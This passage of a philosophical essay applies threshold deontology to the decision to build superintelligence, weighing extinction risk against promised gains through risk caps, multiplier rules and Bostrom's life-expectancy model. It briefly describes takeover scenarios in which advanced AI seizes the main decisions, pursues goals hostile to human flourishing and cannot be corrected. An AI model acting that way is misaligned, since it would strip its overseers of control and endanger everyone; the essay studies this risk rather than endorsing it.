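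The filter is also rather abrupt. If everyone gained three months of healthy life, the total of two billion years would count for nothing, but if everyone gained five months, the total of more than three billion years would count in full. Voorhoeve accepts that the limit is vague, and perhaps gains should count for more as they approach it. That would soften the jump, but with eight billion people, even a small weight for small gains could produce a very large total, so a limited aggregationist has to say that gains below some level have zero weight.

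### Preventing harm and providing extras

Many deontologists think that preventing harm matters more than conferring a benefit of the same size. You may take a stranger's boat without asking to save someone from drowning, but not to give a friend a wonderful afternoon on the lake. If this distinction applies to thresholds, we need to know whether giving people extra decades of life is more like preventing a harm or conferring a benefit.

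As in Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the answer depends on whether we see death from old age as a normal part of life. Most people probably do, and so find it more tragic to die of cancer at 40 than of old age at 90. But if only losses compared with a normal life count as harms, the importance of a cure depends on how common the disease is. It would have been strange to call a vaccine a mere extra when parents normally lost several children to infections.

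Voorhoeve's third step gives a gain less weight the better off the person would be without it, rather than drawing a line between harms and benefits. A 90-year-old who could live to 150 still has a claim, and sixty extra years easily pass the filter, but the claim is weaker than that of a child who will otherwise die at five. This seems better than excluding extra decades altogether. It also means a developer can't treat every year added as equal to every year lost, because many of the people AI might kill are young.

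### People who would not otherwise exist

AI might also allow far more people to exist, perhaps on other planets. On a person-affecting view, their happiness gives us no reason to create them, so it cannot count towards a threshold. Limited aggregation supports the same conclusion, because it is based on individuals' claims, and someone who never exists has no claim that we failed to satisfy.

Suppose, for example, that a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the body to treat infertility, so that a thousand happy children were born. Someone who would permit the killing to save a thousand existing children could consistently forbid it here. On an impersonal view, the new children's happiness would still be good, and one could try to count it towards a threshold. But that would mean giving up the idea that each gain must satisfy somebody's claim, which was the reason for excluding small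 gains. A developer who counts future generations as a benefit of AI would also have to count their absence as a loss from extinction.

### Digital minds

The largest promised benefits might not go to humans at all. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for artificial minds that could get much more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They argue that because people could also create digital minds in enormous numbers, total well-being would eventually be far greater in a world full of them than in one with only life as we know it.

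AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks this line of thought. It compares super-beneficiaries to the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that enjoys resources so much more than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. The essay objects that this still shows that the super-beneficiaries' interests come first. It also objects that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs.

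The philosophical objection is stronger than the evidence about companies. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this is only one person's estimate. The essay also lists friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These relationships are weak evidence of what anyone would do, and the essay acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction.

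Its proposed alternative, Eigenism, gives more weight to the well-being of those more closely connected to us. This would protect humans from being outweighed by distant digital minds. But it might also let a developer in California give less weight to the deaths of strangers in Bangladesh, which is a serious drawback in a theory meant to protect everyone.

A threshold deontologist has a more direct answer to Shulman and Bostrom's argument. Digital minds that nobody has created are in the same position as the thousand possible children, so their future happiness gives them no claim against the people alive now. But if sentient digital minds already existed, it would be hard to justify ignoring them just because they were not human. Deleting one might be as great a loss to it as death is to us, and that loss would pass the filter. A company still could not create billions of them to reach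 the threshold, just as the police could not lure the man in the wheelchair towards the bomb.

The filter does not protect humans against a utility monster, because it removes small gains to many individuals and the monster's gain would be enormous. Voorhoeve's priority for the worse off would reduce the weight of that gain, though perhaps not by enough if the gain were very large. The main protection for humans is the constraint against killing them, together with a high threshold.

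### Losses too small to count

The same rules apply to the losses. A world full of AI would slightly annoy many people, because they dislike automated phone calls or miss dealing with human cashiers. An opponent of AI can't add up eight billion annoyances and set them against the lives of cancer patients. Losing a career might be serious enough to count for some people, since it can damage their health and happiness for years.

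Death for everyone easily passes the filter. Almost every person alive would lose far more than four months, and most would lose decades, so each of them has a serious claim that doesn't depend on adding small losses together. The only exceptions are people about to die anyway. A patient with a week to live would lose less than the filter requires, but killing him would still infringe his right to life, which doesn't depend on how long he has left.

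## How probabilities enter the test

The threshold rules discussed so far compare lives lost with lives saved, as if the agent knew both numbers. A developer of superintelligence knows neither, because the system might kill everyone or nobody, and it might cure most diseases or hardly any. A threshold deontologist therefore also needs a rule for handling risk.

### Three rules

Absolutists also need a rule for risk, and Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that they have only three options, all bad. They could forbid an act if there is any chance that it is of a forbidden kind. But almost any act might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolutist about promises would have to forbid almost everything. They could forbid an act only if it is certain to be of that kind. But hardly anything is certain, and a developer who was 99% sure of killing everyone could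 go ahead if the possible benefits were large enough. Or they could forbid an act once the probability reaches some level in between, which is a risk cap.

Threshold deontologists have more choice. Let *p* be the probability that an act infringes a constraint. Let *E*(*b*) and *E*(*h*) be the expected benefit and the expected harm, which we find by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding up the results. Then an act might be permissible only if:

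- *p* ≤ *c*, whatever the benefit (a risk cap);
- *E*(*b*) ≥ *p* × *W*, where *W* is the amount of good that would justify infringing the constraint for certain (a weighted constraint);
- *E*(*b*) ≥ *m* × *E*(*h*) (the multiplier rule, applied to risk).

Huemer thinks a weighted constraint is the natural choice for anyone who isn't an absolutist. If killing one person for certain would be permissible only to save 1,000, a 1% chance of killing one person would be permissible to save ten.

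The weighted constraint and the multiplier rule agree whenever *W* is *m* times the harm. They differ if some wrongs, such as torture, are worse than the harm they do, or if the harm is certain but the infringement isn't, as when someone shoots an attacker who might be innocent. For AI, *p* depends on which constraint applies. Under a constraint against killing, a 10% chance of extinction makes *p* 10%. Under a constraint against imposing serious risks, *p* is 100% because the developer certainly imposes the risk, so the size of the risk has to affect *W* instead.

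Under a risk cap of 0.1%, a factory with a 0.2% chance of killing one person may not open, even if its medicines would save a million people. Under the multiplier rule with *m* at 50, it could open even if it saved only one person. A threshold deontologist who adopts a cap therefore becomes an absolutist about every risk above it. That seems excessive for a factory, but many people may want it for the risk of extinction.

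### The two skiers

The best-known objection to caps comes from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe that you may kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them by accident. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

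Suppose that your cap is 10% and that each of the two skiers, independently, has an 8% chance of being innocent. The cap allows each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − (1 − 0.08)² = 15.4%, so the cap forbids you to shoot both. You could reply that each shot is a separate act and neither exceeds the cap. But if you could kill both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry a 15.4% risk, so you would have to use two bullets, which is absurd.

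A weighted constraint avoids the problem. If *W* is 50 lives, an 8% chance of killing an innocent person weighs as much as four deaths. Each shot saves ten people, so each is justified. Shooting both skiers weighs as much as eight deaths and saves twenty people. Two shots that are each justified are also justified together, provided that we add up the expected number of wrongful killings instead of using the probability of at least one. The skier case is therefore a problem for caps but not for threshold deontology in general.

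Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defended caps in 2008 by applying them to each person separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. On their view, each skier can object only to his own risk of being wrongly killed. That risk is 8% for each skier, so you may shoot both, however many bullets you use.

Huemer shows that this can go badly wrong. Suppose again that the cap is 10%. A soldier fighting a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it cost:

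- shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant;
- bombing a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 people inside are innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants;
- having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it, along with its million innocent inhabitants.

A cap on the risk to each person forbids only shooting the brother. It allows the soldier to destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities had only a 10% chance of being in the one destroyed. A defender could add a cap on the risk of killing anyone at all, but that would bring back the problem of the skiers.

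Separate caps also fail if an agent endangers the same person more than once. Huemer grants that such cases are fairly rare, but they are normal in AI, because every release of a dangerous model endangers the same eight billion people.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney suggests judging each choice on its own. If you could have shot either skier alone, killing both with one bullet counts as two choices, and you may do it. But if you can only kill both or neither, that is a single choice with a 15.4% risk, so you must let twenty people die. Tarsney accepts that this result is extremely counterintuitive but thinks an absolutist has no better option.

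To show why, he begins with a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If one person may take that risk, a thousand people may each take it with different potential victims. It would be odd if one person could not take all thousand risks over her life, as if she had used up a "moral risk budget". If she can, she can presumably also take them all at once by pressing a button. She would then expect to kill ten people and save 10,000. It hardly seems to matter whether she knows that exactly ten will die, or even knows their names. So she may knowingly kill ten people to save 10,000, which absolutists deny.

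Threshold deontologists can accept this conclusion, and it may help them find the threshold. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of killing one person to save ten, and who thinks we should multiply by probabilities, can't set *m* above 1,000. If they would accept the same risk to save only one person, they can't set it above 100. We have far more experience of taking small risks than of killing one person to save many, so our judgements about risk may be a better guide to *m* than our judgements about terrorists and hostages.

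### Objections to multiplying

Some deontologists reject any rule that multiplies by probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum among the sceptics. The reason it gives is that in standard expected utility theory, the value of an outcome can't depend on how likely the other outcomes were. If developers take a 10% chance of killing everyone and nobody dies, the result, on this theory, is as good as if their system had been safe all along. A deontologist may reply that the developers still wronged everyone by gambling with their lives.

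A threshold deontologist can meet this objection by departing from the standard theory. They could require the developers to show that *E*(*b*) ≥ *m* × *E*(*h*) + *R*, where *R* is the weight of the wrong done just by exposing people to the risk. This makes the test stricter and adds another number that nobody knows how to choose.

Tarsney makes a different objection, that multiplying gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. But he finds it intuitive that the force of a constraint depends on how serious the wrong would be and how likely it is, and he admits that this gives deontologists a reason to multiply. A threshold deontologist, who already accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh a killing, gives up less by multiplying than an absolutist does.

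### Where a cap might come from

Caps also seem arbitrary. If an agent may take a 0.1% risk of killing an innocent person, it is hard to say why 0.2% would be too much. Tarsney tries to derive a cap instead of choosing one. In his example, you have tickets to a big game this afternoon, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun and that breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

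If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you a 50% chance of the best result, keeping a promise, and a 50% chance of a dull afternoon. Going to the game gives you a 50% chance of the worst result, breaking a promise, and a 50% chance of an enjoyable afternoon. Painting is at least as likely as the game to meet any standard you set, and more likely to meet some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and few of them would choose a dominated option. If the chance is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game is slightly more likely to give you at least an enjoyable afternoon. The cap is therefore just under 50%.

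Applied to AI, this would rule out a gamble with a 50% chance of killing everyone. That result is not trivial, since even a 97% risk would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model. But the argument depends on the assumption that respecting the constraint is better than anything the gamble could achieve. Anyone who thinks curing everyone would be even better can reject that assumption, as many threshold deontologists would.

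The cap is also very lax. It would let a judge convict someone who had a 49% chance of being innocent, and it is the same for a white lie as for a killing. Tarsney presents it as a minimum standard that other principles could tighten.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to derive a stricter cap by limiting the value of benefits. Suppose that saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of minus 1,000. Then no number of lives saved could justify a certain killing, but enough could justify up to a 10% risk of one, since 10% of 1,000 is 100. The cap depends entirely on these two numbers, so the arbitrariness now lies in choosing them. But this approach would explain why there could be a highest acceptable risk of extinction even if the possible benefits of AI were unlimited.

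### One victim or a billion

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) raises an objection that matters more for extinction than the example of the skiers does. The paper is about prohibitions that engineers might train into AI systems, but the objection applies equally to people. Some absolutists round small enough probabilities down to zero. If they do this with one in a million, they will be indifferent between a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a billion, when we should obviously prefer to endanger the one. A single probability cap for every kind of killing has the same fault, because it does not depend on how many people would die.

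Barrington proposes rounding the expected amount of wrongdoing instead. If we round to the nearest whole killing, the slight risk from driving to the supermarket becomes zero, and the shopping can justify the trip. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected killings, so it does not round to zero. The risk of extinction would have to be below one in 16 billion to do so. Barrington lets the context determine the unit of rounding, but even rounding to the nearest thousand killings would require a risk below one in 16 million.

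His rule has trouble when someone divides a risk into small parts. A person could split one certain killing into a thousand acts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the death, and the risk of each act would round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely for people who have already taken some of the risk. This is sensible, but it brings back the budget that Tarsney found implausible.

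Defenders of caps could respond more simply, by setting a lower cap for catastrophes that kill more people. The multiplier rule needs no adjustment, because *E*(*h*) already includes the number of victims.

### The Faust parameter

Few people have said what risk of extinction they would accept. One exception is Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote the 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

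Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which someone would not want to halt AI development. He adds that Aaronson hopes AI will save us from other dangers. The kind of benefit matters to a threshold deontologist. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. On limited aggregation, protection from nuclear war would be weighed against those deaths, but learning the true theory of quantum gravity would not, however many people enjoyed it.

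The Faust parameter is the highest risk Aaronson would accept for one particular benefit. He might accept more for a greater benefit, so the parameter is not strictly a risk cap either. Some readers mistook it for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson gave a separate estimate in a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, putting the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least about as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution.

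Equal chances of saving and destroying humanity would satisfy the multiplier rule only if *m* were 1. If *m* is 50, AI would have to be fifty times as likely to save everyone as to kill everyone. With a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of saving everyone would have to be 100%, which is impossible because the two would add up to 102%. Other benefits could make up the difference, but the developer would have to show what they were.

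### What a cap should cover

Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model, because the risks add up. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models too. After 35 releases with independent 2% risks, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

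The total depends on what the cap covers:

| A 2% cap applies to | Example | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 35 models | 51% |
| Each company | 5 companies | 10% |
| The whole enterprise | Any number of models and companies | 2% |

These figures are correct only if the risks are independent, and they may not be. If either every model has the same fatal flaw or none does, the total risk stays at 2% however many models are released, because a safe first release would show that none has the flaw. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so a flaw that did no damage in one might be fatal in the next. In that case, a safe release is only limited evidence that later ones will be safe.

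A cap on the risk from each model is too weak, because a company could evade it by releasing one large advance as several small ones. A cap on the risk from each company is little better. The people at risk have no reason to care which company's model kills them, yet two companies would be allowed twice as much total risk as they would if they merged.

The remaining option is to cap the total risk from the whole enterprise, but Huemer objects to counting other people's risks. If the total risk of punishing an innocent person could never exceed a fixed limit, each jury would have to consider how many people other juries had already convicted. The standard of proof would rise with every trial until no jury could convict anyone.

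This is convincing for courts, where each defendant faces a separate risk and each wrongful conviction is a further injustice. It is much less convincing for extinction, because the releases all threaten the same people with the same loss. If five companies plan to release dangerous models next year, you care about your chance of surviving the year. So it is reasonable for one company's permission to depend on what the others are doing, although someone, presumably governments, would have to decide how to divide the permitted risk among them.

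An enterprise-wide cap also has to settle how to treat past releases. After a release has gone well, the danger from it may be over, so it seems pointless to keep counting it. But if we count only the risk still to come, a company can always say that the next release adds just 2%. The best solution is probably to apply the cap to plans. If releasing one model will predictably lead to 34 more, the developer should have to justify the whole series before starting it. A company's promise to stop after one release should count only if the company is likely to keep it.

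The multiplier rule avoids most of these problems, because each release has to produce enough benefit to justify its own risk. But it sets no limit on the total risk. If every release were beneficial enough, the rule would permit all 35, and we would probably be dead by the end. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a cap as well.

### The Trinity test

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project went ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, although its physicists had not completely ruled out igniting the atmosphere. They wanted further work because their argument that this would not happen was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Häggström notices similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it, although the report said that "further research is needed to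 fully characterize these risks".

Popular accounts credit Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists, with setting a limit on acceptable risk of about three in a million. The story is a weak basis for any argument about AI. A limit is useful only if someone can calculate a probability to compare with it, and the physicists' doubts about their own argument make such a precise figure hard to believe.

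Trinity is also an imperfect precedent for repeated releases. Since the atmosphere could not have ignited, later tests of similar bombs carried no new risk of igniting it. If each AI model can do things the last one couldn't, developers can't conclude from one safe release that later ones will be safe too.

### Tiny probabilities

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths can also give strange results when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't condemn the product on that basis alone. The calculation resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God, since both depend on multiplying a very small probability by a very large gain or loss.

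With *m* at 50, a one-in-a-million risk would be permissible if the product were expected to save 400,000 lives. This seems fairly sensible, since a major medical advance could save that many. The results are much stranger if the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future. Häggström notes that on some estimates of how many people could live if humanity colonized space, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. It would then be impermissible even to cross a street, because doing so might set off a global catastrophe.

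One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it lets absolutist theories give guidance about risk. But if a million independent acts each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, someone who ignores each risk separately ignores a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

Another response is to limit how much value any outcome can have, as in the example where saving lives was worth at most 100 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Beckstead and Thomas, points out that this makes people extremely cautious when things are already going well. If we had nearly reached the limit, we would refuse to save billions more lives if doing so carried even a tiny risk of losing what we already had, because those lives would add almost nothing to the total.

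Without a limit, though, a series of reasonable trades can end very badly. Suppose you are certain to save a million people. You could exchange this for a 99% chance of saving a billion, then reduce your chances by another 1% in exchange for saving a thousand times as many, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after about 1,400 of them you have less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. You could refuse at some point, but it would be hard to explain why that trade was worse than the one before.

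Whichever response we choose must apply to promised benefits as well as to extinction. A company can't dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as too small to matter and also appeal to a one-in-a-million chance that its next model will abolish ageing. Critics of AI face the same restriction. A deontologist may give a harm more weight than a benefit of the same size, but that doesn't justify considering tiny probabilities only when they are probabilities of harm.

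This problem is not very pressing for AI, because the estimated probabilities are large enough that hardly anyone thinks we should ignore them. Aaronson's 2% is close to the chance of rolling a double six, and Häggström thinks the actual risk is well into double digits.

### When nobody knows the probability

These figures are also largely guesswork, which is more troubling. Suppose the evidence supports anything from a 0.1% to a 20% chance of extinction. With *m* at 50, the expected benefit would have to be at least 400 million lives at the lower figure and 80 billion at the higher one. An AI that could be expected to save two billion people would easily pass the test at 0.1% and fail badly at 20%.

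Not knowing whether AI will kill us doesn't make the chance 50%. That figure comes from treating two possibilities as equally likely, and if we list three instead, that AI kills everyone, that it kills some people and that it kills nobody, we get one in three. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends treating possibilities as equally likely when the evidence for them is symmetrical. For example, I have no more reason to think that picking up a pen with my left hand instead of my right will eventually cause a typhoon than that it will prevent one. The evidence about AI isn't symmetrical in this way, because there are many reasons to expect danger and many to expect safety, and they are hard to weigh against each other.

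The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to decide when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. On the first, if different probabilities in the range favour different acts, there may be no fact about what we ought to do. This may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide. The second is more permissive and allows any act that comes out best on at least one probability in the range, so developers could rely on the most reassuring estimate and their critics on the most alarming one. The third is to be averse to ambiguity, which usually means giving extra weight to the less favourable probabilities.

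Deontologists have a special reason to be cautious when the risk is uncertain. A person who wants to infringe someone's rights has to justify it, and "the risk might be low" is a poor justification if the risk might equally be high. This supports Häggström's view that developers must show that the risk is small. But it doesn't follow that the worst estimate should always be used, since a single alarming but badly supported forecast would then be enough to stop any project.

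Caution is easiest to defend when there is a safer option. In a case Frank Jackson devised in 1991, a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows one of the others would be better.

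For AI, the equivalent of drug A might be a narrower medical system, or slower development. The appeal of either depends on how much good it would do. People with a fatal illness have more reason to gamble than Jill's patient. If the patient were dying and drug A would add only a month to his life, he might reasonably ask for B or C. But if a laboratory could identify the poison within that month, he would do much better to take drug A and wait for the result.

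## The projected gains from AI put through the test

Even rough estimates can be useful, because some gambles pass the threshold test on almost any reasonable guess and others fail on almost any. The test needs three numbers: the probability of extinction, the size of the benefit, and the multiplier *m*. People have published estimates of the first two. Nobody can measure *m*, but we can work out how large it would have to be before building superintelligence became impermissible.

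### Estimates of the risk and the gains

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, many of them from a list that the campaign group PauseAI keeps. The estimates range from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the risk at 0.38%, Dario Amodei at 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

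The clearest question, on the forecasting competition website Metaculus, is whether humans will become extinct, or nearly so, by 2100. In March 2026 the average answer was 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Forecasters have an incentive to be optimistic, because they can't lose points for it if humanity dies out.

The other figures are harder to interpret because Growiec and Prettner don't say what question each person was answering. Their own definition of doom includes a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control. Anyone who defines doom that broadly will give a higher figure than someone asked only about everyone's death.

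Many estimates of the risk include the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk into four steps: AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work arrives; it takes over the main decisions; its goals conflict with human flourishing; and, if they don't at first, they go wrong later and cannot be corrected. If each step has a 50% chance, the total risk is about 19%. But a developer deciding whether to build such an AI can't count the chance that it never arrives. Without the first step, the risk is 37.5%, and the threshold test should use this higher figure.

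It would be a mistake to treat the average of these estimates as the actual risk. Growiec and Prettner cite research finding that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If one camp is right, the true risk is far from the average.

Estimates of the gains vary almost as much. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Häggström notes that Amodei has written of a century of scientific progress in a decade. Growiec and Prettner think full automation could raise economic growth from under 2% a year to 20 or 30%, although other economists expect a small or moderate rise. These are all projections from theory, and the medical ones come mostly from people enthusiastic about the technology.

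In Growiec and Prettner's model, the economy grows this fast only if AI takes over the main decisions, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow it down. That takeover also creates the danger, so a developer can't promise both this rate of growth and that humans will stay in charge.

### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

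(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *p* is below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, because it failed to stop ageing, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. He assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage of itself each year, so that progress of 10% a year turns a 20% risk into 18% and then 16.2%. The waits that maximize life expectancy include:

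| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when research progresses quickly. When it progresses very slowly, a long wait is pointless unless the risk is extremely high. The wait is longest when research is slow but still worth waiting for.

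Other assumptions change these results. Some people value benefits less the further away they are. If a benefit loses 3% of its value for each year of delay, most of the 1,400 years count for little, while dying soon is almost as bad as before. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, Bostrom finds that developers should launch at once, because people then have more to lose by waiting. Finally, if each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is about 13 months.

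Giving priority to people who are worse off makes the best launch date earlier, since the old, sick and poor generally gain most from an early launch. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view that would reverse this effect, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. The old would then gain little from a successful launch, while the young would have the most to lose from a failed one. He rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue life after 70 by associating it with pain, loneliness and failing health, which superintelligence might cure. This is a reasonable reply to people who dread old age, but it doesn't answer those who think eighty good years are enough.

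In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, and then slows down. He therefore suggests reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before release ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). When he adds safety tests, the average risk at launch is still between 4% and 21% in his eight scenarios, after developers have waited as long as is worthwhile in the model.

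### Adding a multiplier

Bostrom's models contain no constraint against killing, so the limits in this part are new arithmetic applied to his figures. If the launch succeeds, the average person gains 1,360 years. If it fails, she loses 40. The gain is 34 times the loss, so if a year of life that the developer takes away weighs *m* times as much as a year that the developer provides, the launch is permissible only if:

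(1 − *p*) × 34 ≥ *m* × *p*, or *p* ≤ 34 / (34 + *m*)

We could also count deaths. Success saves everyone now alive from dying of disease or old age, and failure kills the same number of people. The limit is then 1 / (1 + *m*).

There is also a position in between, on which extra years count but gradually lose value. Bostrom takes an estimate of how quickly they do so from research in health economics. On that estimate 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. The highest permissible risks are:

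| *m* | Years | Years that lose value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 93% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 56% | 9% |
| 50 | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 25% | 11% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The choice of measure matters about as much as the choice of *m*. Counting every year equally strongly favours developers, because nearly all the benefit consists of centuries lived beyond a normal lifespan. Counting deaths is rather unfavourable to them, because it ignores that a person AI saves might gain far more than a person AI kills would lose.

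A deontologist has some reason to measure the harm in deaths, because a right to life doesn't depend on how many years its holder has left. But this doesn't settle how to measure the benefit, and a cure for ageing would only postpone deaths. The middle column seems closest to Voorhoeve's view that a gain matters less when the person would be well off without it, although a strong priority for the worse off would lower the limits further.

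We can also turn the calculation round and ask how large *m* can be before a given risk becomes impermissible:

| Estimate of the risk | Largest *m*, counting years | Largest *m*, counting deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 8,900 | 260 |
| Metaculus, 3% | 1,100 | 32 |
| Amodei's lower figure, 10% | 306 | 9 |
| Amodei's higher figure, 25% | 102 | 3 |
| Hinton, 50% | 34 | 1 |
| Yudkowsky, 95% | 1.8 | 0.05 |

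Suppose we set *m* at 50, as Nagel suggests. The launch then passes on both measures if the superforecasters are right and fails on both if Hinton is right. On Amodei's own figures, it passes if we count years but fails if we count deaths. He could therefore defend building superintelligence on a threshold view, but he would have to explain why a thousand extra years for one person can outweigh the deaths of several others.

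All these limits assume that everyone receives the full benefit. A commenter under Bostrom's paper points out that it might go only to billionaires. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else lived as before, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005. Even if a tenth of humanity benefited, the limit would fall as much as if *m* were ten times larger. With *m* at 50 and years as the measure, it would fall from 40% to about 6%. If everyone benefited but gained only 20 years, the limit would be 1%.

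Another commenter objects that Bostrom gives too little weight to medical progress without superintelligence. Bostrom models what would happen if death rates fell before the launch and finds that developers should then wait longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. He replies that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If it did, people would have more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one.

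### What a year of delay costs

Since developers can wait, showing that a launch is better than never launching doesn't show that they may launch now. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay costs about 62 million lives, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose that launching now instead of next year adds *d* percentage points to the risk of extinction. Then haste is permissible only if:

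*m* × *d* ≤ 0.75, or *d* ≤ 0.75 / *m*

If *m* is 1, launching a year earlier is permissible only if it raises the risk of extinction by no more than 0.75 percentage points. The limit falls to 0.075 points if *m* is 10 and 0.015 if *m* is 50. At that last limit, it would be wrong to raise the risk from 5% to 5.02% to launch a year earlier, even though the delay would result in 62 million deaths.

Counting years of life hardly helps developers when the alternative to launching now is launching next year. A person killed by AI would probably have lived to enjoy the benefits of the later launch, so she loses the same long life as someone who dies during the wait, rather than the 40 years she would lose if the alternative were never launching. This removes the factor of 34 that made the earlier limits so high.

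The figure of 62 million overstates the benefit of launching early, because it assumes that success would end all deaths at once. Even with Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, about 6 million people would still die each year. Some people might never get the treatments, and if clinical trials or shortages of doctors were the main obstacle, launching a year earlier might not make the treatments available a full year sooner. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded.

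But the figure leaves out other dangers of waiting. Bostrom points out that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill a great many people in the meantime. If superintelligence would prevent a disaster with a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the 0.75 in the formula would become 0.85. This changes the limits only slightly, though a much larger danger would change them a lot.

#### A problem with the death rate

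Bostrom's recommended waits are also too short because of how he models death. He assumes that people face the same risk of death every year until the launch. For them to have an average of 40 years left, that risk must be 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. Most people with 40 years left will die several decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies.

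If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting one year reduces it by two percentage points. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die during that year. A fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so about 2% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. This offsets the reduction in risk, so the best wait is only eight months. At the real death rate, the corresponding figure is about 0.6%, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7%, which takes roughly ten years. We get this result with *m* at 1, before adding any constraint against killing.

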